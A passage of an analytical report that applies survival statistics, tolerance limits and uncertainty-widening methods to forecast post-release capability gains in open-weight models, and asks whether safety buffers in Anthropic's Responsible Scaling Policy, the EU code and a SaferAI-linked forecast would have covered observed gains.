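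Estimating how much a typical model improves after release requires data in which each row is a released model. The survey's rows are techniques, so a median of 11.5 or 21 can't be read as a typical model's improvement, even if the distribution over techniques were perfect. People apply several techniques with overlapping gains to the same weights, and developers want to predict the result of the best combination anyone tries. The survey also gives every technique equal weight, including those that developers now apply before release.

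### Results known only as minimums

Ten of the 14 lower figures are minimums, which statisticians call censored observations. Treating "over 20" as 20 makes the distribution look too low. Dropping the minimums is worse, because it leaves only 5, 6, 8 and 10, with a median of 7.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and survival methods let them use those patients' data. The standard one is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. With the size of a gain in place of a patient's survival time, it estimates the share of techniques whose gain exceeds x as

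S(x) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

where the product runs over every exactly known gain up to x, dᵢ is the number of techniques with that gain, and nᵢ is the number known to have at least that gain. A technique listed as "over 9" counts in nᵢ up to 9 and then drops out. For the lower figures, the calculation has four steps:

| Exactly known gain | Techniques with at least that gain | Estimated share above it |
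|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 93% |
| 6 | 13 | 86% |
| 8 | 11 | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 69% |

The curve stops at 69% because every figure above 10 is a minimum. The estimated share of the survey's techniques with a CEG above 10 is therefore roughly 69%, with a standard error of 13 percentage points. The curve never falls to 50%, so it doesn't give a median.

To get a median, one has to assume a shape for the distribution and choose the parameters that make the 14 entries most probable. The median is near 60 if the logarithms of the CEGs follow a normal distribution, and near 700 if the CEGs follow a power law starting at 1. The two curves fit the entries about equally well. Since both medians are well above 11.5, that figure is better read as a low estimate than as a central one.

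Kaplan–Meier also assumes that the point where an observation is cut off is unrelated to the true size of the gain. The survey partly violates this assumption, because a stronger technique can beat a larger comparison model, which gives it a higher minimum estimate of its gain.

The same method applies to models that people stopped tracking. Work on Qwen2.5-7B in the OpenThoughts series ended after nine months, so its error at twelve months is at least 2.5. Kaplan–Meier treats such a model as if it would have kept improving like the others that reached 2.5. That is reasonable if a team moved to a newer model for reasons unrelated to the old one's progress, as OpenThoughts seems to have done. If teams usually drop a model because it has stopped improving, the method will overestimate the later gains.

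If the quantity of interest is the most that anyone could ever get from the weights, every result is only a lower bound, and no statistical method can change that. The data then contain no exact values, so the curve never falls. A usable distribution has to describe the best published result by a certain date.

### Counting base models, not fine-tunes

The Open LLM Leaderboard had 197 fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B in early 2025, but they aren't 197 independent tests of a forecast because they all started from the same weights. If Llama 3 8B had unusual room for improvement, most of them would benefit.

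Suppose that m errors each have variance σ² and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ²/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

which is what m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent errors would give. This is the effective sample size. With 197 fine-tunes and a correlation of 0.5, it is 2.0. Even a correlation of 0.1 leaves fewer than ten. However many fine-tunes people make of one base model, its effective sample size for estimating an average can't exceed 1/ρ.

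In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) dealt with a similar problem in a study of 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from physics, medicine and comparisons between laboratories. He checked how reliable his distributions were with a bootstrap, which builds artificial data sets by drawing repeatedly from the real one. He built 1,000 of these sets by drawing whole quantities, each with all its measurements. Drawing single measurements gave margins of error too small to match the actual scatter in the data. For fine-tunes, the equivalent is to draw whole base models, each with all its derivatives.

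The formula above applies to averages. For a worst-case estimate it is simpler to keep only the largest gain for each base model. The ten gains on hacking and security tasks show how much this matters:

| What counts as one case | Cases | Median gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuning result | 10 | 0.6 |
| A base model, at its best result | 6 | 0.9 |
| A model family, at its best result | 3 | 1.2 |

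The median doubles from the first row to the last because each step keeps only the better results. The figures are rough, since the underlying data come from different tests. Counting model families instead of individual models could be justified, because the three Qwen3 models share a developer, a design and much of their training data, but that would leave only three cases, which are too few for a distribution.

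Errors can also be linked across families. *DeepSeek-R1* reported six improved models from two families at once, and a forecaster who had missed reasoning distillation would have been wrong about all six for the same reason. In physics, too, measurements that agreed with each other have been wrong together. According to *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016), an essay on the history of physical constants, measured values of the speed of light dipped in the 1930s and 1940s, which led some physicists to propose that light itself was changing speed.

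### How many cases a 95% limit needs

The simplest upper limit for a new model's forecast error is the largest past error. If the n past errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 values is equally likely, the next error exceeds the past maximum with probability 1/(n + 1). With 19 past cases, that probability is 5%.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 19 cases give a reliable 95% limit. The 5% is an average over all the records of 19 cases that somebody might have collected. A developer has only one record, and its maximum may happen to be low. To guard against this, let q be the true 95% quantile of the errors. Each independent case falls below q with probability 0.95, so all n do with probability 0.95ⁿ. If the developer wants at most a 5% chance that the record never reaches q, then

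0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

The largest error among 59 independent cases is therefore a tolerance limit: with 95% confidence, at least 95% of forecast errors will not exceed it. A developer who distrusts the largest error and uses the second largest needs 93 cases for the same confidence.

| Independent past cases | Chance that the next one exceeds the maximum | Confidence that the maximum covers 95% of future cases | Share of future cases covered with 95% confidence |
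|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14% | 26% | 61% |
| 14 | 6.7% | 51% | 81% |
| 19 | 5% | 62% | 85% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 95% | 95% |

The first row covers the six base models with measured hacking gains. The largest gain is 2.30, for Qwen3-32B. Even if the six models were fully independent, a developer could be 95% confident only that at least 61% of similar models would gain 2.30 or less. Adding the six gains from agent work, law and general ability brings the total to sixteen gains but only nine base models, because three models appear in both groups.

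### When a new method arrives

These limits hold only if the next case is exchangeable with the past ones. Suppose that in September 2024 Alibaba had collected errors for 59 independent base models. None of those errors would have reflected reasoning distillation, so the largest would have been no guide to how much Qwen2.5 was about to improve. A new method also affects many models at once, so a limit that should fail for one model in twenty can fail for most of them within months.

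Exchangeability can also fail more gradually. AI agents can now post-train a small model for tens of dollars, so a model released today may get many more attempts at improvement than one released in 2023. The extra attempts alone should raise its best result.

Bailey describes how, for the LEP particle collider's first five years, nobody running it considered that local trains might affect its measurements of the Z boson's mass. Electric current from the railway was leaking through the collider's vacuum pipe and changing its magnetic field. No stated margin of error could have included this effect, because nobody had thought of it. Forecasters can still allow for such surprises by widening the tails of their error distribution, assigning a separate probability to new methods, and refitting the distribution often.

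### Wider tails, and how wide

Physicists have stated the uncertainty of their results for over a century, so others can check how often later values fell outside the error bars. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) compared older values with later, more accurate ones. For 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties, the later value fell outside the 98% confidence interval, when this should have happened for only 2%. In seven other sets of measurements, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

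One of their examples is Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge. It was off by only 0.6%, but that was three times his stated standard deviation. The error came from a wrong value for the viscosity of air. Another example is a quantity in particle physics that researchers had measured six times before 1973. The six results agreed reasonably well, but later measurements differ from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations.

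Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, used this history to derive a correction. He took 340 pairs of old and new measurements from nuclear and particle physics and divided each change by the old standard deviation. In his three data sets, 15% to 30% of the changes exceeded 2 standard deviations, compared with the 5% expected if errors were normally distributed. About 5% exceeded 4 standard deviations, roughly 700 times as many as in a normal distribution.

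His explanation is that researchers misjudge their own uncertainty by varying amounts. Let t be the true standard deviation divided by the stated one. If t were always 1, the errors would be normal. Shlyakhter instead lets t spread upward from 1, following half of a bell curve with width u. Averaging over all values of t gives a distribution with much longer tails. For u of at least 1 and errors of at least 3 stated standard deviations, the chance of an error larger than x is approximately

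e^(−x/(0.7u + 0.6)).

A value of u near 1 fits the physical measurements. He also examined United Nations population projections for 1985 and American energy projections for 1990, and found that u was about 3 for both. To use the method, a forecaster finds old estimates of a similar kind, estimates u from their errors, and widens the new range to match.

Suppose a developer predicts that fine-tuning will add 0.6 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The upper end of the 95% range depends on u as follows:

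| Assumption about the developer | Standard deviations on each side | Upper end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Judges uncertainty perfectly (u = 0) | 1.96 | 1.2 |
| Errs like physicists (u = 1) | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Errs like population and energy forecasters (u = 3) | about 8 | 3.0 |

Only the last range would include Qwen3-32B's gain of 2.30. The last row is also the closest comparison, because the gain depends on what other people do with the weights in the coming months, just as energy use depends on what people and companies do.

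Even a u of 3 may be too small. In a companion chapter, *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, Shlyakhter (1994) reports leaving out the 144 of 544 energy projections (about a quarter) that missed by more than 100 times their stated uncertainty. He thought uncertainty in the model's inputs could not explain such large misses. That may justify excluding them from a study of input uncertainty, but a developer making an irreversible decision needs to include them.

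The chapter also found that overconfidence persisted despite experience. As physicists measured the neutron's lifetime more precisely, their errors and their error bars shrank in about the same proportion. The energy projections made three years ahead were somewhat more accurate than those made seven years ahead, but their stated ranges were also narrower, so surprises were just as common. Better elicitation before release could likewise reduce errors without making surprises less common if developers respond by stating tighter limits.

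Bailey's larger study agrees well with Shlyakhter's correction. He compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided each difference by the pair's combined uncertainty. 95% of these ratios should fall below 1.96, but the actual threshold was 3.5 in medicine, 3.7 in particle physics and 4.0 in nuclear physics. It was 9.0 in comparisons where many laboratories measured the same sample without knowing the expected result. Researchers may therefore agree partly because they know what result to expect.

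Differences of more than five standard deviations made up 2% of the medical comparisons and 12% of the comparisons between laboratories. Under a normal distribution, they would make up fewer than one in a million. Bailey found that Student's t distribution with about 2 or 3 degrees of freedom fits such data. With 2 degrees of freedom, doubling a large threshold reduces the chance of exceeding it only to about a quarter of what it was.

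Forecasters cannot calculate u directly for open-weight models, because developers have published almost no ranges to compare with later results, so they have to borrow the value from another field. A widened range that runs up to 3.0 may also be too wide to help with a decision. Shlyakhter recommends stating the correction separately from the original estimate, so that anyone who disagrees with the correction can remove it.

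### A separate probability for a new method

Stretching the whole distribution is a crude way to represent an event that either happens or doesn't. A forecaster can model the event directly. If π is the chance that an important new method arrives within the forecast period, the chance that the error E exceeds x is

P(E > x) = (1 − π) · P(E > x with known methods) + π · P(E > x with a new method).

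π can be estimated with a rule that *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* calls the Turing–Good estimator. If N cases have produced K big surprises, counting the first case as a surprise, the probability that the next case is a surprise is about K/N. We can treat the 16 quarters from 2023 to 2026 as the cases. If early instruction tuning is the first surprise and reasoning training is the second, the probability is 2/16, or 12.5%, per quarter and 41% over a year. Counting training on recordings of agents' work as a third surprise raises these figures to 19% and 56%. π is very uncertain because the rule assumes that surprises are uncorrelated and the count depends on what one considers a surprise.

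Suppose that known methods produce an error above 2 in 5% of cases, and that a new method does so in half of them, roughly as distillation did for Qwen2.5 on AIME 2024. With π at 41%, the total chance of an error above 2 is

0.59 × 5% + 0.41 × 50% = 23%.

Nearly nine tenths of that comes from the second term. Better measurements of ordinary fine-tunes would hardly change the result, because the risk of a large error depends mostly on two numbers that a forecaster has to guess.

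### Refitting, and the shortage of cases

A forecaster can also refit the distribution at regular intervals, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for their capability boundaries. They expect a really new kind of training to put more models than expected above the old boundary in the next period, and they would then fit a new one. Refitting corrects the forecast for the next release, but it comes too late for weights that people have already downloaded.

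Each refit also requires a decision about how much weight to give old data. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* warns that people give too much weight to the first results in a field, because for a while those are the only results. In a simple simulation, an estimator that counted its first nine data points twice approached the true value slowly and with a bias. The 2023 survey could easily get too much weight in forecasts of post-release gains, because its figures were early and memorable but describe models that few people still use.

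Dropping old cases keeps the data relevant but makes it harder to collect the 59 independent cases needed for a 95% limit. Even if ten new base models per quarter had well-measured errors, which would be many more than at present, collecting 59 cases would take six quarters. If an important new method has a 12.5% chance of arriving each quarter, the probability that at least one arrives during that time is 1 − 0.875⁶, or 55%. The oldest cases would therefore more likely than not predate a major change in how people improve models.

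## Would proposed safety margins have covered the gains?

A developer who can't predict later gains precisely can still allow for them by restricting a model while its test results are some distance below the dangerous level. Davidson and colleagues recommended this kind of "safety buffer" in December 2023. Developers would, for example, count a dangerous task as passed at a lower success rate. They did not propose how large the buffer should be.

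### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) had already set a numerical safety margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy defines levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic aimed to design its tests to trigger while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the next level. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computation, so it works much like the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Anthropic also promised to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

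Most of the buffer was meant to cover continued training. If a model just missed the alarm, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test, leaving a factor of only 6/4, or 1.5, for other improvements. A finished model in the same position would have the full factor of six. But Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and did not design the buffer for open-weight models. It warned that a model at the next level might never pass its safety tests if the weights were released, because users could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

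Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer after 13 months, when the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. Instead, it had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". According to a footnote, this includes some headroom in case somebody steals the model and improves it in the following months, but estimating such effects is "very difficult". The policy also calls for thorough testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. These are intervals between tests rather than safety margins, and Anthropic counted the improvements in months because it had no way to measure their effect.

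The exception for surprising advances could exclude important gains in open-weight models. DeepSeek published its distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B four months after Alibaba released the original, within a six-month window. A developer could reasonably have called that advance surprising, in which case a margin with this exception would not have had to cover it.

In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it did not design its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as chain-of-thought prompting or picking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk of seriously underestimating its models to be low. Still, the 2023 survey gives chain of thought a CEG of over 9 on many benchmarks, so tests that leave out one technique could in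 principle miss a gain larger than the whole buffer.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets no numerical buffer. In the policy's list of changes, Anthropic writes that the science of evaluations is not mature enough to predict "the precise buffer we should require". Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months explaining how it judges the risks of its models.

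### The European code

The European Union published the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Companies that sign it recognise that they will often need state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. They also accept that evaluation continues through "the entire model lifecycle".

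METR (2025) drew on the code to outline a company safety framework that includes evaluations with "appropriate safety margins". The word "appropriate" leaves each developer to choose and defend the width of its margin. Continued evaluation can reveal that a margin was too narrow, but by then it is too late for weights that have already been published.

### A forecast of tenfold growth per year

A developer choosing a width needs to know how fast enhancements improve. Eli and Joel, the researchers working with SaferAI, published their forecast on 8 March 2024. Eli and Joel built it in four steps:

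1. They listed techniques by date, from few-shot prompting (putting solved examples in the prompt) in May 2020 to the LATS agent in October 2023.
2. They lowered most published CEGs to guess the gain on an "average task". For example, they put the gain from teaching a model to browse the web at 20 for answering questions, but at 8 for the average task.
3. Within each of five categories, they multiplied the gains after shrinking the smaller one. Browsing has a gain of 8 and a searchable store of text a gain of 2, but the two overlap heavily, so the total is 8 × 2^0.2, or about 9.
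4. They sorted the five category totals from largest to smallest and multiplied them, raising the second to the power 0.6, the third to 0.6², and so on.

By October 2023, the category totals were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. Multiplying them with the shrinking exponents gives about 45,000, compared with almost a billion without the exponents.

The line fitted to these totals rises by a factor of 10 per year. This rate depends on an exponent of 0.6, which is largely a guess, and values from 0.3 to 0.8 give factors of 4 to 40 per year. Eli and Joel ask readers not to take the rate too seriously. The forecast has no end date, but they expect diminishing returns for any single model. For example, they doubt that any enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

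Taken at face value, the forecast shows how long a buffer would last:

| Forecast growth per year | Fourfold buffer lasts | Sixfold buffer lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 12 months | 16 months |
| 10 times | 7 months | 9 months |
| 40 times | 5 months | 6 months |

Later results agree only loosely with the forecast. At the central rate, a model should gain a factor of about 2 in four months, but in that time distillation improved Qwen2.5-32B on GPQA Diamond by the equivalent of 12 to 24 times its pretraining compute. The miss is less serious than it looks, because the forecast is for an average task and this is a single test on which reasoning helps. For Qwen3-32B, the forecast implies a factor of about 15 after fourteen months. OpenThoughts-Agent's gain of 1.01 in log-odds is equivalent to a factor of about 10 if tenfold compute adds 1 to the log-odds, or about 100 if it adds 0.5. The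 size of the forecast was therefore plausible, but the evidence can't confirm it.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a newer estimate from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, instead measures how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. The author expects it to fall by a factor of about 20 over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. That figure includes better ways of pretraining new models, which don't improve weights people have already downloaded.

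### How many techniques would have used up a buffer?

A technique in the 2023 survey exceeds a fourfold buffer if its CEG is above 4, and a sixfold buffer if its CEG is above 6. The last row of the table uses Eli and Joel's guesses for the average task, which cover 12 of the survey's 14 techniques.

| Gain used for each technique | Above 4 | Above 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey's figure for its best benchmarks | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
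| Survey's lower figure, where it gives two | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Eli and Joel's guess for the average task | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Each of the 14 techniques would have used up a fourfold buffer by itself on the benchmarks where it helped most. These results make the buffer look worse than it was, partly because many of the gains are narrow. At least five of the techniques had a CEG of about 2 or less on some other test. Few-shot prompting, for example, had a CEG of over 26 on one collection of language tasks but only about 2 on two question-answering tests. A buffer for biological risk only has to cover gains that help with biology.

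Developers now also apply many of these techniques before release, so a good pre-release test already includes much of their benefit. Only gains beyond that test's result count against the safety margin.

The test also overstates how well the buffer would have worked, because it covers only one technique at a time. Two techniques with a CEG of 3 would each fit within a fourfold buffer, but together they would exceed it, with a CEG of 3 × 3^0.6, or 5.8, using Eli and Joel's exponent of 0.6. Techniques sometimes combine better than that. On HotpotQA, Eli and Joel estimated a CEG of 4 for ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with actions, and 400 for LATS. They had expected the two to overlap, but their estimate for the combination was about 1,850, more than the 1,600 they would get by multiplying the separate estimates. All three estimates come from a line fitted to only two models.

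The AlphaCode example doesn't depend on a fitted line. With the other enhancements in place, a 300-million-parameter model that generated a million programs per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter model that generated a thousand. Davidson and colleagues estimate the gain from the extra programs alone at over 100.

Recent fine-tunes are a fairer test because most of them start from models that developers had already tuned. The record has sixteen such gains, ten of them in hacking and security. Converting a sixfold buffer to log-odds requires an assumption about how much extra compute helps, which nobody has measured for most of these tasks. If tenfold compute adds 0.5, which is roughly Epoch AI's rate for GPQA Diamond at scores near 50%, the buffer equals 0.39 and covers three of the sixteen gains. If tenfold compute adds 1, the buffer equals 0.78 and covers eleven.

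### A margin set in success rates

Developers can avoid this conversion by setting the margin directly in test scores. Anthropic's 2023 policy also did this in its tests of whether a model could act autonomously. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the warning threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic reasoned that somebody could probably improve a 10% success rate easily.

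The policy lists five sample tasks. A model with a 10% chance of success on every try would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing each task and a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five, so it would usually set off the alarm.

If danger begins at a 50% success rate, a model at 10% has a safety margin of 2.2 in log-odds. Only one of the sixteen fine-tuning gains is larger, the 2.30 that CVE-Factory added to Qwen3-32B. Reasoning distillation added 2.0 to 2.6 to Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024, which is about the size of the margin. The margin would also be too narrow if danger begins below 50%, which is possible because an attacker who can check results in private may need only one success in a hundred tries.

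### The dispute over wide margins

At the central rate of the SaferAI-linked forecast, a safety margin would have to be a hundredfold to cover two years of improvement. If each year a developer's new models had ten times the effective compute of the previous year's, that margin would require the developer to stop publishing weights two years before its models became dangerous as released. If the gains turned out to be small, or didn't help with anything dangerous, the public would have lost two years of harmless open-weight models.

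OpenAI's fine-tuned version of gpt-oss scored close to o3 in biology, and METR placed o3 near the High threshold. Even a modest safety margin would therefore probably have blocked the release of gpt-oss, which no later result has shown to be dangerous.

Anthropic's first policy addressed margins that were too wide. If an alarm went off and closer study showed the test was "overly conservative", Anthropic would design a new test and continue training. This requires a developer to know how wide its margin is, but a year later Anthropic said it could not confidently predict this with its techniques.

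The main reply to the case against wide margins is that a developer can't correct a mistake after publishing the weights. Under the 2023 policy, if a deployed model proved more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and add safeguards for existing ones. Davidson and colleagues argue that developers need a smaller buffer if they monitor how people use a model and block risky enhancements. None of these measures works on copies that people have already downloaded.

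Let B be the benefit of a release, H the harm if the model later becomes dangerous, and p the probability that it does. Publishing the weights is worthwhile only if pH is less than B, so p must be below B/H. If the owner of a closed model could withdraw it after a tenth of the harm, p could be as high as 10B/H. For the same benefit, the highest acceptable probability is therefore ten times lower for an open-weight model.

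That smaller chance can require a much wider margin. If the developer states a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds but is as overconfident as the population and energy forecasters, Shlyakhter's correction adds about 1.9 log-odds to the margin for each tenfold cut in the chance of exceeding it. That is almost as much as distillation added to Qwen2.5-32B. The calculation supports wider margins for open weights, but also the critics' point that such margins would rule out many releases.

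Developers can reduce the conflict by finding more of the gains before release. For Qwen3.5-0.8B on MATH-500, testing with thinking mode off would have cut the margin needed from 44 points to 3. OpenAI uses malicious fine-tuning to find gains in dangerous skills. A developer that is still unsure can give vetted testers access first and publish the weights later. The delay has drawbacks, but the developer can end it at any time.
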